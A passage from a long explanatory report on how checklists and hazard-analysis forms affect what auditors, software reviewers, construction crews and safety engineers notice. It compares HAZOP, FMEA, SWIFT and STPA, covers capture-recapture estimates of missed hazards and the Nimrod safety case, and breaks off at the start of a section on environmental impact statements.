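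The experiment shows that a form can make people less wary of a matter it doesn't cover. The auditors became more lenient, but the cases had no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that they made more errors. It also doesn't show a failure of imagination, since the researchers presented the accounting method to everyone and asked about it. The auditors don't seem to have noticed the shift, as every group reported, on average, having looked critically at the accounts.

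A different kind of prompt had the opposite effect on auditors. In a 2000 experiment by Lowe and Reckers, which van Rinsum and colleagues also summarise, a decision aid made auditors think about the harm that a favourable opinion could do. This led them to require the client to write down obsolete stock against its explicit wish.

### Reading software specifications for faults

Before programmers build a system, somebody usually writes a requirements specification, which describes what the software must do. Reviewers then read it for faults. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili compared three ways of reading a specification, using 48 graduate students as reviewers. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and published the results under the same main title.

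The reviewers worked in teams of three. Each reviewer had two hours to read a specification alone, using one of these methods:

- Ad hoc readers received a classification of faults with eight broad types, such as "missing interface" and "ambiguous information", and no further help.
- Checklist readers also received a list of detailed questions, which the researchers had collected from several industrial checklists.
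- Scenario readers each followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types. The three members of a team could therefore divide the classes among them.

One specification described a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant, and had 42 known faults. The other described a car's cruise control and had 26. Teams found these average shares of the known faults:

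| Reviewers and specification | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Checklist readers did worst in every row. Among students, the difference between checklist and ad hoc readers was not statistically significant. Among professionals, ad hoc readers did significantly better, though each figure for professionals averages only two teams.

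The ad hoc readers had the eight types of fault to work from, so the comparison is between broad headings alone and broad headings with specific questions added. The questions didn't help, even though they covered most of the known faults. Porter and Votta describe checklist questions as general and short of concrete strategies for answering them. A reader can agree that the question "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" matters and still have no better idea of where to look. Working through the questions also uses up some of the two hours.

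Although a scenario is narrower than a checklist, looking for one kind of fault, such as inconsistent data types, doesn't seem to have made people overlook others. Porter and colleagues found that students with scenarios were better at detecting the faults their scenario targeted and no worse at detecting others. Team results also support this. The scenarios together addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered, yet one student team found 74% of the faults in the water level specification. The team must have found roughly a quarter of the faults without a scenario for them.

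Scenarios gave readers a procedure, but they also divided the work among them, which could explain much of the scenarios' advantage. If three readers each find 20% of the faults, the team finds 20% when they all find the same ones and 60% when they find entirely different ones. Three people with the same checklist are more likely to find the same faults. An organisation could reduce this overlap by giving its assessors different forms, whatever the forms contained.

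Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, found a similar result when 18 practitioners inspected software designs. Some read from the point of view of a particular stakeholder, and their teams found 41% more defects than teams with checklists. Nobody read without an aid, so the study can't show whether the checklist was better than none.

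Laitenberger and colleagues also argue directly that checklists narrow what inspectors look for, because organisations often write them from records of past defects and inspectors then ignore types that nobody has detected before. That's plausible, but their experiment measured total defects and didn't separate new types from old ones. The evidence for scenarios is mixed too. Two student experiments failed to confirm their advantage. In another experiment, ad hoc readers found more defects than readers whose scenarios followed a method for measuring software size, which the researchers attributed to differences in experience.

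The software experiments also measured how many faults people find and then fail to report, which most studies miss. Reviewers read alone, then met as a team to compile a joint list. Among the professionals, an average of 6.7% of the known faults were found by a member but left off the team's list, and another 5.0% were first found in the meeting. Porter and Votta suggest that reviewers let colleagues talk them out of a fault, or forgot why they had thought it was one. The losses didn't depend on the reading method. A finished document can therefore omit a harm that somebody noticed, for reasons unrelated to the template.

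### Ten kinds of energy

Construction researchers first look at which hazards people miss without prompts. For *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020) showed photographs of building work to 287 workers with an average of 13 years in the industry. Each worker looked at two of the 16 photographs and reported the hazards they saw. The researchers sorted the hazards by the type of energy that could injure somebody.

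| Type of energy | Example | Average share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Fall from an unprotected edge | 60% |
| Electrical | Overhead power line | 44% |
| Temperature | Hot surface | 43% |
| Motion | Moving heavy equipment | 43% |
| Pressure | Compressed gas cylinder | 15% |
| Chemical | Fumes | 9% |
| Radiation | Ultraviolet light from welding | 5% |

The workers missed many hazards of every kind and almost all hazards of some kinds. Photographs may exaggerate the difference, since fumes are easier to notice on a building site than in a picture. But the memory experiments with category names suggest that headings should help most where people miss whole categories.

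Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2013), in *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics*, tested a strategy built around such headings. Six crews learned to think through ten energy sources before starting a job: gravity, motion, mechanical, electrical, pressure, temperature, chemical, biological, radiation and sound. Before learning the strategy, they identified and discussed an average of 38% of the hazards they later faced. The strategy improved this figure by 31%.

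That 31% could mean a rise from 38% to about 50%, or a much larger rise from 38% to 69%. The Construction Industry Institute's *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition*, a 2013 report on the same project, gives the scores for each crew and shows that the gains are in percentage points:

| Crew | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 40% | 66% | 26 |
| Electrical | 39% | 70% | 31 |
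| Hydro-testing | 39% | 77% | 38 |
| Civil | 40% | 55% | 15 |
| Plumbing and piping | 30% | 53% | 23 |
| Equipment operators | 46% | 64% | 18 |

The simple average of the gains is 25 points, and the 31 is a weighted figure. Either is a big improvement.

The study's design makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. Three crews on the same site began under their usual arrangements, and the researchers introduced the strategy to one crew at a time, two work periods apart. Each crew's scores rose when it was introduced to the strategy, whereas the weather or a new site manager should have raised all three crews' scores together.

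It's harder to say which part of the strategy worked. Along with the energy prompts, crews received goals, feedback on their performance and a detailed scheme for rating their safety meetings. The project also tested two other strategies, a virtual building site and a magnetic board for displaying hazards, and both produced average gains of between 24 and 30 points. All three strategies included energy prompts and feedback. A crew that received feedback but no prompts would have helped to separate the effects of the two. A member of the research team also sat on the panels that counted the hazards.

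Later evidence from companies is weaker. In its *Annual Safety in Practice Report*, the Construction Safety Research Alliance says that firms using the ten prompts, now in the form of an "Energy Wheel", had injury rates about 43% below their baseline. But it also says that firms that considered alternatives to the standard injury rate saw that rate rise by about 30%, perhaps because employees became more willing to report injuries. If reporting can change the rate that much, a lower rate doesn't show that crews found more hazards.

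### Why broad headings may work differently

The ten energy sources are closer to the guide words of HAZOP than to a checklist. An assessor can simply tick "worn blade", but for "gravity" they have to look at the job and work out what could fall. The Construction Industry Institute advises against turning its meeting scheme into a checklist, because much of the benefit in its trials came from the rich content and from judging a meeting's quality.

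Another advantage of the energy headings over most harm taxonomies is that they are based on a theory of injury, which is that people get hurt when energy escapes and reaches them. If the theory is right, every physical injury belongs under one of the headings, so "all other problems" has little left to cover. Headings such as "legal" and "social" have no comparable theory behind them, so nobody can be confident that a set of them is complete. The success of the energy prompts is therefore good evidence for broad headings that cover their whole subject, but much weaker evidence for broad headings in general.

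Even for workplace hazards, the ten energy sources are incomplete. Uddin and colleagues studied only physical hazards that an observer could see, and left out stress and conflict at work. A crew could discuss all ten sources thoroughly without mentioning that its members had worked twelve days in a row. CHASNZ's *Measuring What Matters Most*, a set of workshop slides from a New Zealand construction safety body, presents the wheel as a way to support people's instinct about hazards, not to replace it, which is consistent with using prompts only after free listing.

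### Experience, and people who know the list

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it risky to credit any one feature of a list with the result.

| Study | What the list contained | Was the target on it? | Could someone exploit the list? | Result with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asare and Wright | Risk factors for fraud | Only as clues | Yes | Lower rating of a real fraud |
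| Bierstaker and Thibodeau | Questions about controls | Probably | Yes | More weaknesses found |
| Van Rinsum and colleagues | Specific disclosures | No | Yes | More lenient judgements |
| Porter and Votta | Detailed questions about faults | Mostly | No | No gain, and a loss for professionals |
| Albert and colleagues | Ten energy sources | Under a heading | No | Many more hazards found |

Experience doesn't seem to protect people from a bad list. Nearly everyone in these studies was a professional, including the auditors who went wrong. In the software experiments, the gap between ad hoc and checklist reading was 7 and 12 percentage points for professionals, and 2 and 7 for students. There were too few professional teams to show that experts suffer more, but they may, because someone with a good method of their own has more to lose when a form interrupts it. In the experiment by van Rinsum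 and colleagues, auditors who worked for an audit committee were less likely to say they had used a structured approach if they had completed the checklist, which suggests that it displaced a structure they already had.

The other difference is whether anyone can gain from a list's gaps. A finance director can read the published red flags and commit a fraud that shows few of them, whereas a trench doesn't become more dangerous because a crew's form omits trenches. Similarly, if the library's form makes staff check for a false address, a thief who wants an angle grinder will bring a real one. An adversary is likely to choose harms that aren't on the list, so a list that was accurate when written can become less accurate through use.

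No experiment here let an adversary adapt to the list, so the size of this effect is unknown, but there is some evidence on what helps. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a dissertation on fraud detection, reports that auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when a prompt made them explicitly link the warning signs to what the client's managers wanted to achieve. Managers can avoid a particular warning sign more easily than they can avoid having a motive. Asare and Wright also concluded that auditors need more strategic reasoning when the risk of fraud is high.

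High risk may instead push auditors towards the list. In an experiment with 118 audit practitioners, Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008, *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*) found that participants relied more on a decision aid's recommendation when the client's internal controls were risky or a lawsuit was more likely. An auditor who fears a lawsuit has good reason to follow a standard procedure, since it is easier to defend in court than a hunch. But people may then rely most on a form when an unlisted problem would do the most damage.

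### Scoring harms that nobody has listed

Almost all studies that count what people find check it against an answer key. Porter and Votta counted the faults that researchers already knew about. In the photograph study by Uddin and colleagues, 17 safety professionals compiled the key, using the energy sources to guide their search. A worker who spotted something outside the key got no credit for it. When the key and the prompts come from the same classification, a test tends to overstate how much the prompts help, because it gives no credit for finding what both miss.

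An answer key can still measure narrowing if it includes harms that the form omits. The software experiments had such a key, which marked the faults that the checklist did not cover. Comparing how many of those faults the checklist readers and the ad hoc readers found would have come close to testing for narrowing, but the published results for the professionals give only each team's total.

The construction project used a better measure in a supporting test with photographs. The researchers divided the number of hazards a crew found by the number found by either the crew or the expert panel, so a crew got credit for hazards the experts had missed. All six crews that used the meeting scheme improved on this measure too. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from hazards the panel had missed.

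Some harms can't be captured by any list that people complete in advance. CHASNZ reports that, over 4,800 worker-hours of observation, crews identified 45% of hazards and missed 35% because of blind spots, while the other 20% weren't reasonably identifiable before work began. The Construction Industry Institute tested a magnetic board that let crews add hazards during the job. Its six crews identified an average of 52% of hazards before they had the board, 76% when they planned with it, and 82% once they could add what they noticed while working.

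## How much do engineering hazard analysis methods miss?

Nobody has a complete list of the ways a chemical plant or a hospital clinic can go wrong, so researchers can't directly measure how many hazards a real analysis misses. Instead, they have two teams analyse the same system, sometimes with different methods, and count the hazards that appear on both lists. In two hospital studies, only about a third of each list also appeared on the other, while two defence contractors eventually agreed on more than four-fifths of theirs. Low agreement means that at least one list is incomplete, but it doesn't show that a form caused the omissions. High agreement can be misleading if both teams worked from the same form, because they may have missed the same hazards.

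### Four worksheets for one car

The main engineering methods differ in where the analyst starts, which is easiest to see on a single system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) analyses a forward collision avoidance system, which brakes a car automatically when a crash is likely. A radar and a camera detect objects ahead. A collision controller estimates the probability of a crash and warns the driver if there is a risk. If the driver doesn't respond, the collision controller signals two other controllers, which apply the brakes and cut the engine's power. If the driver responds in time, the system resets.

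Such a system might allow the following accident. The warning sounds, the driver presses the brake pedal too lightly, the system counts this as a response and resets, and the car hits the vehicle ahead. Every component has worked as designed. (The accident is hypothetical, and whether a real car would allow it depends on the details of the reset.)

In the table below, the FMEA and STPA examples come from Sulaman and colleagues' worksheets, and the other two are invented.

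| Method | What the worksheet asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Guide word, deviation, causes, consequences, action | Crash signal to the brakes, "late": overloaded processor; car brakes too late; set a time limit |
| FMEA | Component, function, failure mode, cause, effect, scores | Brake actuator: manual braking fails to activate; software defect; possible crash; score of 80 |
| SWIFT | Question category, "what if?", consequences, safeguards, recommendation | Maintenance: what if a garage refits the radar at an angle? Car misses obstacles; no safeguard; test after repairs |
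| STPA | Command, effect if it is missing, unsafe, mistimed or cut short, causes | Crash signal with no obstacle: car brakes without need; faulty estimate of crash probability |

*The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) describes how engineers carry out HAZOP, the guide-word method. A team of about six takes one flow at a time, such as the liquid in a pipe, and applies each guide word to properties such as pressure and temperature. For each deviation, the team looks for causes and consequences and decides whether the design needs to change. In a car's electronics, the flows are signals. Applying "less" to the driver's pressure on the pedal leads the team to the light-braking accident, if the diagram includes the driver. HAZOP is weaker on harms that involve no deviation. For example, drivers may come to trust the system and watch the road less while every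 signal remains as intended.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail, called its failure modes, and traces their effects up to the whole system. No component fails in the light-braking accident, so no worksheet entry would prompt the analyst to consider it. FMEA also normally considers one cause at a time, so it can miss two small faults that are dangerous only in combination.

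Many versions of FMEA also rank the failures. Sulaman and colleagues scored severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplied the three, which gave the brake actuator 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. Multiplying the scores can rank a serious hazard low. An attacker imitating one of the car's sensors got the maximum severity but the minimum probability, for a total of 15. That low probability is hard to justify, since an attacker chooses when to try.

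SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, is a faster alternative to HAZOP. The team uses broad categories, such as maintenance or human error, to ask "what if?" questions about a whole system or subsystem. Somebody may well ask about light braking, but no step of the method requires it. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, *SWIFT*, warns that the analysis will probably overlook important weaknesses if the team doesn't ask about them. Reviewers also find such oversights hard to detect, because they have no formal structure to check the questions against.

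STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst draws a diagram of the system's commands and feedback, then asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA can therefore cover accidents in which every component works, the main kind that FMEA leaves out. A reset while the driver is barely braking would count as an unsafe command. Sulaman and colleagues' STPA worksheet has a row for the reset signal, but the only hazard they recorded there was a missing reset, which could cause unwanted braking. An analyst can therefore miss a hazard even when the method has a place for it. STPA is more likely to leave out harms that don't involve control. For example, an electrical fire in the radar unit doesn't fit naturally into an analysis that began with collisions as the only loss to prevent.

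### Prompts that were too specific

Pumfrey's attempt to make HAZOP's general guide words more precise is a useful test of whether they should be. Pumfrey was adapting the method to software and first drew up a table of tightly defined guide words, such as "stuck at 1" or "old data", for each type of data and communication channel. Pumfrey then led a team of five that tried this approach on part of an aircraft's electronics at British Aerospace.

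The table turned out to be more of a hindrance than a help. Situations kept arising that its words didn't fit, so the team had to revise the words and then go back over finished pages. Afterwards the members said they would have preferred six general prompts:

- omission, when an expected output doesn't occur;
- commission, when an output occurs that shouldn't;
- early;
- late;
- a wrong value that the system could detect;
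- a wrong value that it could not.

Pumfrey adopted the general prompts for the later studies. In the early ones, the analysts had suggested important deviations that didn't fit the predefined structure. The specific words made these problems harder to record and used up time, but hadn't stopped the analysts from thinking of them. The team got through only seven flows in two days, though an unfamiliar notation and arguments about procedure also slowed it down. Nobody analysed the same flows with the general prompts, so the evidence from the trial is the participants' opinion, not a count of missed hazards. Even with the awkward table, the team confirmed a suspected hazard that the system's earlier hazard analysis hadn't included.

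Pumfrey also found that engineers in these case studies almost always knew about the most significant problems before any formal analysis began. They resented spending a lot of time on techniques that confirmed what they already knew. If that is typical, engineers could list many of the worst hazards of a familiar system on a blank sheet of paper, and the worksheet is useful for finding the less obvious ones. However, most participants knew their systems very well, and people assessing something new would have less knowledge to draw on.

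Software can make a form stricter than its designer intended. Engineers in several industrial studies admitted to Pumfrey that they invented details or accepted default answers because the software required an entry in every field before they could continue. A reader of the finished worksheet can't tell those entries from real ones.

The Ministry of Defence's SWIFT guidance, like the international guide to risk assessment, tells teams to turn to a checklist only after brainstorming, so that it doesn't become a "cheat sheet". The leader is meant to hold the checklist back and use it to prompt the team. But the guidance also tells the leader to circulate a checklist of issues to the whole team before the first session, so a team that follows this instruction will have read the list before it brainstorms.

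### Different methods and different people

The best-known comparison of two methods comes from a London service that monitors patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) held workshops there on the same day for SWIFT and HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare. Each workshop had a different group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

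| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

More than half of the risks on each list had no counterpart on the other, and the serious risks matched no better than the rest. Of the 12 risks that the HFMEA group both rated highest and marked for further analysis, none had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

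The two groups contained different people and had different amounts of time, so this doesn't show that the worksheets led people to different risks. SWIFT produced about 30 risks an hour and HFMEA about 13, although the HFMEA group also had to score its risks and consider which needed more analysis. Nine of the ten participants said the process needed more time, so both lists would probably have grown with more of it. Matching the risks also required judgement. Two researchers who compared the lists separately agreed only moderately at first, and they added the "partly" category for doubtful cases.

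The failures that a hazard analysis identifies can depend on who carries it out, even when the method is the same. For the thesis *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) recruited two hospital teams to analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams followed the same FMEA steps and broke the process of care down in a similar way. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Shebl concluded that FMEA is reliable for mapping a process, but not for identifying or scoring its failures.

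So 34% of each list also appeared on the other. In the warfarin clinic, counting a partial match as half, 37% of the SWIFT list appeared on the HFMEA list, and 32% of the HFMEA list appeared on the SWIFT list. People using the same form disagreed about as much as people using different forms. The studies covered different processes and used their own matching rules, so the figures are this close partly by luck. But the figures give little reason to think that most of the disagreement at the clinic came from the methods rather than the people.

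Sulaman and colleagues found more overlap on the car. One of them had applied STPA in an earlier study, and another, who hadn't seen the results, applied FMEA. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. The published summary gives 13 hazards found by both methods, eight found only by FMEA and nine found only by STPA. But in the detailed matching, two pairs of FMEA entries each correspond to a single STPA entry, so the methods share 11 hazards, and STPA's other 11 have no counterpart in the FMEA.

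STPA's advocates argue that it finds hazards from software and from interactions between components that older methods can't. The comparison gives limited support for this. STPA found all the interaction hazards that FMEA found, plus a couple that FMEA missed. But FMEA did about as well on software and found more hazards from failing components. With one analyst per method and so few hazards, differences of this size could easily come from the analysts. The comparison is still useful because STPA's developers had taken part in much of the earlier work that favoured it.

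Neither analyst found any hazards involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves little human input. That explanation seems too generous, since a driver can respond to the warning, reset the system and override the automatic braking.

### Hazards left off the worksheet

Potts and colleagues also compared the two lists with what people had already learned about the warfarin clinic from incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings. The lists overlapped with these sources even less than they overlapped with each other, so the analyses had missed harms that other people had already named.

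Earlier work had identified communication with family doctors and other health services as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Potts and colleagues attribute this to the task diagram, which covered only the work that the service controlled directly. The diagram therefore left out patients' moves between organisations, where the most serious risks arose. Because it was drawn before either group saw a worksheet, it narrowed both analyses equally, and comparing the two lists would not have revealed the omission.

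The diagram can't explain every omission. One step on it included taking a blood sample, yet neither group mentioned hygiene or safe needle handling. Neither mentioned that the electronic record might disagree with the paper record that patients keep. Both groups could have included these hazards, but apparently they didn't think of them or thought them too obvious to mention.

In one case, the form itself does seem to have made assessors leave out a harm they had thought of. Earlier work had found that patients' understanding of their treatment was a central safety issue. The HFMEA group raised it but "parked" the discussion because it didn't fit the structure of the process. The worksheet was suited to failures at particular steps, so it had no good place for a problem that affected every step. The final list left out the general problem and included only a narrow version of it, the failure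 to make sure that a patient understands a new dose.

Workshops also leave out hazards on purpose. Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, examines HAZOP, FMEA and similar workshops as a process that can itself fail, and points out that teams normally record a hazard only if they consider it credible. This keeps the worksheet short but leaves no record of what the team rejected. Pumfrey describes what has become the usual solution in HAZOP, which is to record every deviation the team discusses and give a reason for dismissing the harmless ones. This takes more writing, but lets somebody else check the team's judgement.

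Turner advises teams that divide a system into sections to examine each boundary twice, once from each side, asking what could enter from the neighbouring section and what could leave for it. If the warfarin clinic had done this at its own outer boundary, it would have had to consider what it sends to family doctors and what they send back.

### Estimating what nobody found

Comparing two lists can also suggest how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some, tag them and release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. Caseley, Guerra and Froome apply this method to hazards in *Measuring Hazard Identification*.

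Suppose one team finds *N*₁ hazards, another finds *N*₂, and *N*₁₂ of these are on both lists. If the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find, the second team should find the same share of the first team's hazards as it finds of all the hazards, *N*:

*N*₁₂ / *N*₁ = *N*₂ / *N*, and so *N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂.

For example, suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 30, with 15 in common. The second team found 15 of the first team's 20, or three-quarters, so its 30 hazards should be three-quarters of the total, which makes the total 40.

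Caseley and colleagues applied the formula to the hazard logs of two contractors competing to supply equipment for a British military vehicle. By the end of the assessment phase, one log had 40 hazards and the other had 41, with 35 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47. The contractors had found 46 between them, so the estimate implies they missed only one.

At the midpoint, the same contractors had 45 and 33 hazards with 22 in common, which gives an estimate of about 68. These figures leave out some possible enhancements that the project later dropped. Caseley and colleagues plausibly suggest that the process had matured by the second comparison, but a different auditor matched the hazards that time, and matching is subjective. For instance, one contractor's log had a single entry for "human error", where the other's had three more specific hazards, such as inadequate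 training. An auditor who accepts broad matches will find more overlap and so estimate a lower total.

The formula gives very different pictures of the studies above:

| Lists compared | Hazards on each | On both | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors, midpoint | 45 and 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| Defence contractors, end | 40 and 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |
| SWIFT and HFMEA, warfarin clinic | 61 and 72 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 |
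| Two teams with the same FMEA, antibiotics | 50 and 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 |
| FMEA and STPA, car | 19 and 22 | 11 | 30 | 38 |

Potts and colleagues calculated the figure of 190 themselves, using a slightly different version of the formula. The last two estimates come from applying the formula to the published counts, with the car's paired FMEA entries merged. By these estimates, the two groups at the warfarin clinic together found a little under 60% of the risks, and the two antibiotic teams together found about the same share.

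These totals depend on the assumption that every hazard is equally easy to find. Caseley and colleagues warn that two teams may both find the easy hazards and miss the hard ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. In the car example, neither analyst listed a human-error hazard, so the estimate of 38 makes no allowance for such hazards.

### When both teams use the same form

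A form creates exactly this problem, because it makes the same hazards easy for everyone who uses it. Suppose that a system has 100 hazards and that a form lists 60 of them. Two teams use the form separately, and each finds 80% of the listed hazards and 10% of the unlisted ones. If they work independently within each group, both teams find 64% of the listed hazards (0.8 × 0.8) and 1% of the unlisted ones (0.1 × 0.1). On average, that gives:

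| | Present | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 60 | 48 | 38.4 |
| Unlisted | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 38.8 |

The estimate is 52 × 52 / 38.8, or about 70 hazards. Together the teams have found about 65, so they would conclude that roughly five remain. They would be wrong even though they worked independently and agreed closely, because 35 remain, almost all of them unlisted.

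Applying the formula to each group separately doesn't fix this, because there are too few unlisted finds to estimate anything from. With average counts, the formula gives the correct totals, since 48 × 48 / 38.4 is 60 and 4 × 4 / 0.4 is 40. But an average overlap of 0.4 means that the teams would have no unlisted hazard in common about two-thirds of the time, and the formula would then divide by zero.

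Changing what the second team does works better. In the next table, the first team uses the form as before and finds 52 hazards.

| Second team | Finds | Shared with the first team | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the same form | 52 | 38.8 | 70 |
| Uses no form and finds 40% of each group | 40 | 20.8 | 100 |
| Uses a form that lists only the other 40 hazards | 38 | 8 | 247 |

The estimate in the middle row is correct even though the second team finds fewer hazards than it would with the form. The formula works if just one of the two teams finds listed and unlisted hazards equally easily. People without a form don't quite do this, because they tend to remember dramatic or recent dangers, so 100 is the best case. Still, you can learn more about what the form misses from a modest list written without it than from a second completed form.

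The bottom row shows the opposite error. When two forms direct people to different hazards, their findings overlap little, and the formula overestimates how many hazards remain. The estimate of 190 for the warfarin clinic could be too high for this reason, if SWIFT and HFMEA direct people to different hazards. It could also be too low, because both groups worked from the same task diagram.

The estimate for the defence contractors is probably too low. Both worked to the same military standard and used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Caseley and colleagues count the common standard and similar techniques among the reasons for confidence in the comparison. These similarities make the comparison between the two contractors fairer, but they weaken it as an estimate of what both missed. The figure of 47 is best read as the number of hazards that those techniques tend to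 find.

### Checking against accidents

The other way to judge a list is to wait and see what goes wrong. Suokas, a safety researcher whose work Caseley and colleagues describe, proposed separate measures for this and for how thoroughly a method does its own job:

- Coverage is the share of hazards that a method identifies, out of all those found in the experiment that belong to the method's "search pattern".
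- Validity is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the method had identified.

In Suokas's experiments, HAZOP scored 89% for coverage and 71% for validity. The coverage score excludes hazards of kinds that HAZOP doesn't look for, which coverage in the earlier sense would include. A method could therefore score 100% on Suokas's coverage measure and still miss most of what could go wrong. The validity score includes the kinds of hazard that HAZOP doesn't look for, which may partly explain why it was lower.

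In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) ran a similar check on the two antibiotic teams. The hospitals' incident database contained 22 relevant reports over three years. The teams had identified the types of failure in 13 of them (59%). The other nine were two prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a drug to swallow instead of inject, and seven omitted doses. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported type of failure.

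The worksheet is hard to blame for narrowing in this case. In FMEA, teams consider how each step could fail, and the most obvious failure in giving a dose is omitting it. The form did not discourage that answer, though it did not prompt it either. A HAZOP team would have had to apply the guide word "no" to the same step. The teams may well have missed omitted doses because their form gave them too little help, and a more prescriptive one could have prevented the error.

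Incident reports are only a partial check on what an analysis missed. The ones in this study recorded no harm or minor harm, so they can't show whether the teams had foreseen the worst outcomes. A new technology has few accidents to check against, so its assessors are left comparing lists of hazards with each other.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire while flying over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that an exposed hot pipe ignited leaking fuel. The aircraft already had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe to use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry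 into the loss, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

The Review's explanation is that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, says the task became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". That phrase describes how people treated the task, and people can treat a good form that way too, so it doesn't show that the form narrowed what they looked for.

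Haste is another possible cause, and it does shorten lists elsewhere. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes a radiotherapy training seminar where participants had little time for discussion and mainly identified common failures from routine practice. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports a hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 assessments and dropped seven because nobody had time. The Nimrod team had more time. Its safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the part of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Some of the work may still have been rushed, since those four years could include long periods of little activity, but a lack of time isn't an obvious explanation for the whole failure.

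Incentives are a better explanation. An air force that already depends on an aircraft and a company contracted to deliver a document about it both have reason to prefer the conclusion that it is safe. Haddon-Cave blames "incompetence, complacency and cynicism", and one would expect at least the last two from people who thought they knew the answer and mainly needed a document.

Haddon-Cave also concludes in the Review that if the team had drawn up the safety case with proper skill, care and attention, it would have identified the fire risks and the loss would not have occurred. He compares the safety case with a more careful one, not with an assessment that used no form. His conclusion suggests that the team could have identified the fire risks using the required document.

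The paperwork may still have made the failure easier to overlook. A long, finished safety case looks like evidence that somebody has thought hard about the risks, even if nobody has. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had said that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Showing that the form did more than give false reassurance would require evidence that its headings drew the analysts' attention away from the fuel and the hot pipe, or that somebody noticed the danger and had nowhere to record it. The assumption that the aircraft was safe is a simpler explanation, and it would probably have had the same effect without the form.

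## Which impacts have environmental impact statements left out?

An environmental impact statement predicts what a project, such as a dam or a motorway, will do to its surroundings. These statements are public, so researchers can compare them years later with what happened. The few who have done so found many vague predictions and some wrong ones, but only a handful of impacts that nobody had predicted. The most prominent recent omission was the oil drilling and refining that a Utah railway would encourage. Everyone involved knew about it, and the US Supreme Court ruled that the agency didn't have to assess it.

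### From screening to decision

The practice began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of January 1970, usually called NEPA. Over the next decade, 75 federal agencies wrote 10,475 statements, according to Paul Culhane's chapter in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). More than two dozen American states, Canada and most members of the European Community copied the procedure more or less faithfully. It runs roughly like this:

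1. Screening: the agency decides how much analysis the project needs.
2. Scoping: the agency decides which impacts and alternatives to cover, usually after asking other agencies and the public.
3. Prediction: specialists estimate the impacts of the project and of the alternatives, including doing nothing.
4. Comment: the agency publishes a draft, takes responses and issues a final version.
5. Decision: the agency must consider the statement but may still approve a harmful project.

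The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the Act, sets out three possible results of screening in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Kinds of action that normally have no significant effect get a "categorical exclusion". If significant effects are unlikely or their significance is unknown, the agency writes a short environmental assessment. Only projects with significant effects need a full statement. An impact can therefore be left out during screening or scoping, before any specialist tries to predict it.

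### A table with 8,800 boxes

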